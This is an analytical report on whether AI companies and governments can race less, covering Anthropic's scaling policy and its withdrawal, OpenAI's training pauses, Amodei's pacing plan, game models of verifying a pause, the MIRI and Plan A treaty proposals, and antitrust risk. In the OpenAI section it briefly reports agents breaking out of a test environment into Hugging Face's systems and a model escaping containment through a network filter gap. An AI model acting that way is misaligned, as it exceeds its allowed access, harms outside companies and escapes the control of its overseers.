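AI's commercial value gives companies and countries a reason to race. The germ weapons Nixon gave up earned nothing, and the artillery shells Bush gave up cost money to guard. An AI company that stops loses customers and investment, and a country that stops loses some of the economic and medical benefits. Ovchinnikov had to disguise civilian research as weapons work to get it funded, whereas AI attracts money for both civilian and military uses. A company could reduce its losses by selling its existing models while it paused work on stronger ones, but it would lose customers as rivals improved theirs.

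Private ownership also favours racing, at least between companies. Bush could withdraw thousands of warheads with one speech because his government owned them all, whereas an AI executive can stop only one company. A government could stop all the companies in its territory, but it would need a law or their consent, and the companies would have money to oppose it. The Soviet biological programme suggests that state ownership would not remove the problem entirely, since the scientists and officers who ran it lobbied just as hard inside the government.

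AI development is hard to monitor, which again favours racing. Nobody could hide a 10-megaton explosion in the atmosphere, but from outside a data centre, a training run looks much like other computing. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones. Unless inspectors can examine chips and training runs, a side that stops cannot be sure that its rival has stopped, and will also struggle to prove its own restraint. A Chinese official touring a quiet American laboratory might suspect, as the Soviet health minister apparently did, that the work had moved.

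Fast copying mostly strengthens the case for restraint by the leader. Because followers learn from the leader's advances, the leader gains less from each one than a nuclear power gained from a secret design. If the leader stops, followers can still use what it has already released, as the Soviet programme used old American research. A pause would also be easier to reverse than the destruction of a warhead, because a company could keep its models, chips and staff. That makes a pause less risky to try, but also less convincing to a rival.

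The risk of accidents that cross borders is another reason for restraint. The Sverdlovsk leak killed people near the plant and nobody in America, so a country could gain by letting its rival run such risks alone, but an AI system that escaped control might harm every country. Fallout from nuclear tests is a closer comparison because it reached people everywhere, including in the states that caused it. Concern about fallout helped bring about the 1963 ban, but only after 18 years of testing, and the superpowers gave up only the tests that spread the most fallout. This suggests that governments will more readily limit the AI development that visibly endangers their own people than halt all of it, though an AI disaster might not give the gradual warning that fallout did.

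The most serious difference is that AI lacks stable deterrence. This makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes halting alone more dangerous and so favours racing for a side deciding by itself. Each superpower that held back kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy its rival, so a mistake about the rival's intentions could not be fatal. The Lowy Institute argues that AI offers no such protection, because the first state to build artificial general intelligence could gain a lasting monopoly, which gives each side a reason to launch an unfinished system before the other does. It concludes that building more chips and bigger models would only bring disaster closer, and that the two sides must change the terms of their competition.

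That conclusion depends on how likely such a monopoly is. If existing nuclear forces would still deter an AI-armed rival, as they deterred a Soviet Union with secret germ weapons, the United States could survive being wrong about China for a while. If they would not, a long halt might leave the United States in a position like Ukraine's, with a promise from a stronger rival and no way to enforce it.

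## Restraint tried by AI companies and governments

The governments that gave up germ weapons and nuclear artillery lost little, but an AI company that holds back delays a product it wants to sell. Between 2023 and 2026, a few companies held back, or promised to, without waiting for their competitors to do the same. Most of these steps were small, but they are the most direct evidence of whether AI developers copy a competitor's restraint, exploit it, or abandon their own.

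### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would require. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If the company could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

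The promise had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people thought this conditional promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

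Anthropic hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, which it called a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to follow safety plans. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such a framework. Laws in California and New York now require similar frameworks.

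The policies that competitors adopted required little of them at first, because the most demanding safeguards applied only to more capable models that nobody had built yet. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a model with "high" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needs them during development too. The competitors' quick response to Anthropic's example suggests that an AI company can get others to copy a commitment while it still requires little of them, though competitors facing the same public concerns might have written such policies anyway.

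### Why Anthropic withdrew it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

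Anthropic also had practical reasons for changing its policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so they gave Anthropic weak evidence for asking others to act. Governments had done less than it hoped. According to a RAND study, the security needed to keep the most capable state-backed thieves from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

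Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing safeguards and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
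- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The first commitment fits the formal models, in which a developer with a comfortable lead has the most reason to slow down. The second is conditional restraint. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case that worries Anthropic most.

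Williams and Freund, researchers who published their assessment with the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and might give other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release would attract much less attention. They came to prefer the new policy because they thought it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the original promise could not have done much to reassure competitors.

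### Whether a lone pause would achieve anything

In a June 2026 post about AI that helps build its successors, Anthropic argued for a pause in the most advanced development but said it could not pause alone because less cautious developers would continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one competitor will always refuse.

A critic argued online that Anthropic had considered only one effect of pausing alone, the loss of its lead. The critic described a three-month pause in which Anthropic would stop improving its models, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask others to join. In the critic's view, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under great pressure to stop too, because their leaders had said they would if others did. Politicians would have to take the danger seriously. Companies further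 behind could hardly catch up in three months, and Anthropic might gain the trust of customers and investors.

The critic's main evidence was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking. Anthropic had decided against an immediate general release, and the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. But holding back a finished model does not slow development, and an official's call for an institute is a much smaller step than a competitor's pause. Others in the discussion objected that a company could surprise the world by pausing alone only once and would have little chance of starting a global pause, and that stopping all work on better models would probably hurt revenue.

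Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by doing so.

### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI took the first costly steps to slow development itself. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had critical hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework therefore required the company to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

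OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. New monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

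In a second incident, on 20 September, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in a network filter, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

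These pauses show that a leading company can stop alone despite competition. The August slowdown shows that a safety framework can affect what a company does. OpenAI followed its own framework less than six months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. However, OpenAI's pauses were short and followed security failures in its own systems. A company whose models break into other companies' computers has a selfish reason to stop and fix the problem, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused trouble.

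### The September plan

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of AI companies to which he links. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
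3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which is to give evaluators from groups such as the research organisation METR desks, passes and company computers. The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were just unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls this a serious measure but points out that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. Amodei says this step makes later promises about pace verifiable.

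Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace itself, and promised to give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported a slowdown provided no small group controlled it.

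Two days later Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for legislation or for the antitrust exemption that Amodei had said they needed before they could coordinate some limits. He said they would need the government mainly for international coordination. He was not calling for a stop, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, but he accepted that progress should be slower than it could be. He also said that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run would be safe, before any reinforcement learning that it expected to make a model much more capable. He hoped other companies would develop their own versions.

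### What the two governments did

Trump and China's foreign ministry both rejected the proposal. The *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, called it an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of governing AI. Chinese critics had some grounds for suspicion, because the plan asked China to share in the restraint while remaining behind the United States. Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did not want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies.

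Both governments took smaller steps that month. During a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September it issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. The accord carries no penalties. According to Amodei, it advocates industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators.

Trump's refusal did not rule out all cooperation on safety. A hotline can help after an accident, and evaluators can reveal bad practice, but neither requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. Both take few resources and are useful even to a government that intends to win the race.

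Within hours, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access, but both companies have found the promise harder to keep than to make. Both have begun letting evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes that neither gives them an employee's full access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and find full access expensive and annoying.

### A six-week delay

On 18 November, after more than two months of talk about pacing, signatories to a statement arranged by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its withdrawn promise to pause. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

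Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a public offering that raised 81.3 billion dollars. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic had taken alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describe the main ones:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.
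- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it becomes better at detecting misuse. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's training delay did not follow a safety incident, according to Amodei. That makes the delay the clearest case of a company slowing development because of a danger it expected.

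Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. Anthropic has lost less than six weeks of progress because it has continued smaller-scale research. If another American company is at a similar level, Anthropic's delay hardly changes the national lead, so fear of China is a weak reason for one company not to delay.

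Amodei also wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This is about four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own. The difference roughly shows how much more restraint he thinks is reasonable when competitors have to accept it too.

Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The company had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where it listed the effect of safety measures on its progress as a business risk. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something. But it points out that Anthropic released new models in September and early November, so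 the delay did not stop the company from selling better products that autumn.

The delay was a weaker first move than the ones Osgood recommended, because outsiders could not verify it and Anthropic disclosed it only after it had begun. Anthropic also asked mainly for legislation, not for a matching step from its competitors.

### Which steps competitors matched

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a statement. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, and shared safety standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. They also published OpenAI's progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this information was valuable to competitors. They did not announce a new delay to match Anthropic's.

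| Step | Cost to the company | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall short, 2023 | Low at first, possibly very high later | Many adopted similar policies, then Anthropic withdrew the promise |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months, though development continued | OpenAI later slowed Astra over a similar danger, under its own rules |
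| OpenAI pauses some training, August and September 2026 | Significant delays to research | Anthropic later delayed a training run, but did not present it as a response |
| Anthropic admits evaluators, September 2026 | Low to moderate | OpenAI promised the same that day |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks, partly offset by smaller research | OpenAI called for shared standards |
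| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capability research, November 2026 | Low | Too recent to tell |

Competitors quickly copied the steps that required little sacrifice, but it is less clear whether they copied the ones that required more. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed training within a few months of each other, but each gave its own reasons, and neither made its pause conditional on the other's. They may have influenced each other, or both may have been reacting to the same dangers.

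There is little evidence yet that a competitor exploited a pause. In September, a Google executive spoke of early signs that AI was improving itself, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Critics contrasted this with Anthropic's delay. But Google must have done most of the work on those models before Anthropic disclosed the delay, so the releases show that Google was not slowing down, not that it sped up to take advantage. Anthropic withdrew its promise mainly because it feared that a competitor would overtake a company that stopped for a year. Nobody has tested this, and a pause of two or six weeks is too short to do so.

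### Example, profit or cover

Amodei explains Anthropic's behaviour as a race to the top, by which he means showing that responsible practices are possible and making it worthwhile for competitors to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

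The strategy of setting an example for competitors to copy can explain why practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt spread. It works less well for delays. A company that refuses to copy an evaluator programme may lose recruits, but one that refuses to copy a training delay gains time on its competitor. Amodei says the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

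A second explanation is commercial. Karpf notes that when Anthropic called for a slower pace, it was already beating OpenAI and was telling investors that its potential market was worth 30 trillion dollars. A general slowdown would help it stay ahead, much as a halt in nuclear testing preserved the American advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules and keep others out. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the November essay, though Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy them that day. The commercial explanation fits calls for shared limits better than it fits lone delays, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would ask for limits and keep training at full speed in the meantime.

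The harshest critics think companies talk about restraint as cover for racing. A company that says it would stop if everyone else did can sound responsible without changing anything, and the signatories of the November statement saw this kind of contradiction in Anthropic's conduct. The June statement fits the critics' view well, but OpenAI's halted training runs and Anthropic's delay fit it less well, because both companies gave up time on work that mattered to them.

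Anthropic's next decision will help distinguish between these explanations. If the company finds in January that its safeguards are still not good enough while competitors are training stronger models, a longer delay would hurt the company much more than the first six weeks did.

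## Whether mutual restraint can be checked and kept

When Anthropic delayed training its next model, its competitors had to take the company's word for it. If each side can tell whether the other is cheating in time to respond, each can hold back on condition that the other does too, and the case for holding back alone matters less. Otherwise, each must either race or trust its rival.

### What inspectors would look at

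Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. Most plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement therefore start with chips. Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would confirm that the declared chips are there, find out what they are being used for, and search for undeclared chips.

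Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A mechanism on each chip could instead prove the chip's location remotely.

It is harder to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt to the development of superintelligence, judged that remote methods were still at an early stage and that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. IFP recommends that a US government centre and the AI industry form a consortium to prototype and deploy verification technology, which suggests that much of it is not ready. An agreement in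 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors inside data centres.

Undeclared chips are the hardest problem, because inspectors would have to show that none exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties, though it concludes that verification may be workable. Intelligence agencies could combine sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and reports from whistleblowers. Sales records alone would miss chips already smuggled into China.

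### Why time runs out on a pause

Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how much monitoring a pause needs. In its model, a leading country and a following country agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 2.5. If one resumes without being caught, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If both race, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and did not estimate them.

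Monitoring changes the result because a country that discovers cheating in time can resume development too, which leaves the cheating country with 1 instead of 3.2. If the chance of discovery is 32 per cent, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still remove the incentive to cheat. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so this level of monitoring is a poor safeguard against a government that miscalculates.

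Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 instead of 1), so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Cooperation is possible only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains.

The cost of monitoring depends on how quickly a cheat could catch up with the paused leader. If inspectors have half as long to discover a violation, they need twice as much monitoring for the same chance of catching it. In Gan's example, enough monitoring costs about 10.3/*w*, where *w* is the available time in months, and it is worth paying for only if *w* is at least 6.9.

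The later in the pause a secret programme starts, the less time it needs to make the same advance. Both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.

| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of complying after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
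| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Since a race is worth 1, the countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8. After that, too little of the pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before development resumes on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, it costs 1.72 on the first day, which is more than the agreement is worth, so they never sign.

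Other changes also move the date when cooperation ends. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, complying becomes more valuable and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. American chip controls may therefore make a pause easier to enforce.

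The threat to resume racing must also be believable. In the scenario behind Gan's model, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Resuming becomes the better choice only after about six months of safety research. When the model includes those risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A more dangerous race makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes the threat that enforces the agreement less believable.

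Gan may overestimate the follower's incentive to cheat. In the game, overtaking the paused leader decides the race, but in the simulation a follower that cheats from the first day still finishes second, because the leader pulls ahead again after the pause. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less to gain by cheating.

### Progress that stays inside a company

Companies can hide progress by not releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of two competing firms by letting new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before deployment. A firm can then race while its rival, seeing only older AI systems, continues at the safe pace. By the time the rival reacts, the first firm has a lead it can keep.

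When the danger is high, the firms can sustain a safe pace however long the hidden period is, and when it is low, they cannot sustain one at all. When the danger is moderate, they can do so only if the hidden period is short enough. With the profit and safety figures used earlier and a constant hazard, the longest hidden period that still allows a safe pace is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, both of which are in the moderate range.

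Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay. The evaluators would have to tell competitors how capable the company's unreleased models are, which the company may regard as a trade secret. They also assume in their model that hidden systems pose no danger until deployment, but a hidden system can harm outsiders before they know it exists, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

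### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a country is complying can also threaten its security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn where the country is vulnerable, but if they see less, the rival cannot be sure it is complying. Sometimes no amount of openness is both safe and sufficient, so two countries that would gain from an agreement cannot reach one. The ban on biological weapons avoided this problem by leaving out inspections, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

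This argument applies to some checks on AI more than to others. Counting chips reveals the size and location of data centres, which would help a saboteur, but large data centres are hard to hide anyway. Examining a training run could expose methods worth stealing, as well as any military systems that might run in the same building. Chips could eventually be used to confirm that a country had obeyed a rule without revealing anything else, but the conflict between proof and secrecy is at its worst while inspectors still need physical access.

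Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources that inspections use. Suppose each country also loses secrets worth 0.3 by admitting inspectors. It will then spend only 1.2 on monitoring instead of 1.5, and cooperation will end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. The leader's secrets are probably worth more, because its methods are the most worth copying.

### Two plans for a treaty

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so companies had already exceeded the proposed limit in 2025. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025),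 or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

The draft also bans research on better general-purpose algorithms, because the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to five after one year, and after three years even a single chip would need monitoring. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but it is much harder to check what people are thinking about than how many chips they own.

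The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a different agreement, called Plan A, and presents it as a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that countries declare their computing power and pause all new training. After long negotiations, they resume training under "total research transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Companies keep the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private so that a secret project cannot use them to speed up its own research. According to Gan, the countries pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

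| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States gives up | Its lead in AI and the benefits of more capable models | Its lead in algorithms |
| What China gives up | Its own progress towards more capable models | Any chance of matching American computing power during the deal |
| What both expose | Chips, training runs and researchers | Computing power and nearly all AI research |
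| Intended length | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | About ten years |
| If one side cheats | Sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt its project | If the deal collapses, both sides lose their new data centres |

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, says sharing algorithms is a serious concession to China and gives it a reason to sign. In return, the United States locks in an advantage in computing power. He says negotiators could adjust these terms if either side thought them unfair.

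Plan A has an unusual method of enforcement. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's centres are within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal collapses, each country is supposed to destroy its data centres before its rival can seize them. Coe and Vaynman see vulnerability as an obstacle to arms control, whereas Plan A relies on it to make both sides comply. But a government has less reason to comply if it doubts that its rival would destroy the data centres. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the plan, acknowledges that any surviving data centres would speed up the race that followed.

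MIRI's proposed agreement would leave existing chips in use, so a country that openly abandoned the agreement could also move quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a breakout might take a decade or more, but MIRI thinks this would cost too much and be politically harder.

Plan A and MIRI disagree mainly about how long a treaty can last. Plan A argues that a full halt could collapse within a decade or so and restart the race in worse conditions, so it proposes using the time to develop AI slowly. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent. MIRI doubts that researchers can solve the safety problems quickly and would rather not build the systems at all. Gan's example is discouraging for both, since cooperation ends in less than two years. Plan A would let computing power double only once a year instead of every six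 months, which should help.

MIRI acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept its agreement. It proposes starting with openness and confidence-building measures, which would also test whether inspections work before either country's safety depends on them.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

An agreement among American companies to pause may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering its benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that courts might treat an agreed pause this way. A company that pauses alone faces little risk under this law because it has made no agreement with its competitors.

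Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. The US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

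Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause reliable, but they also make it legally riskier because they help prove in court that an agreement exists. Each company could instead sign a contract with an independent auditor who decides when it must pause. That would be easier to defend in court, but one company's failed test could still halt another company's work.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that an agreed slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of an agreement, the plaintiffs cite the executives' public support for Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and a July statement in which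 senior employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The subscribers' complaint says competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

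The executives' statements seem to be weak evidence of a deal, because OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed training separately and for their own reasons. The lawsuit could still discourage companies from making the more definite promises that a competitor could rely on.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but a waiver for conversations might not protect a binding limit on development. Felstead wants clearer guidance from the government, but thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period would avoid the problem in the same way if Congress enacted it. Until such a law exists, a company can lawfully slow down and hope that others follow,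 but it takes a legal risk if it asks them to promise to slow down too.
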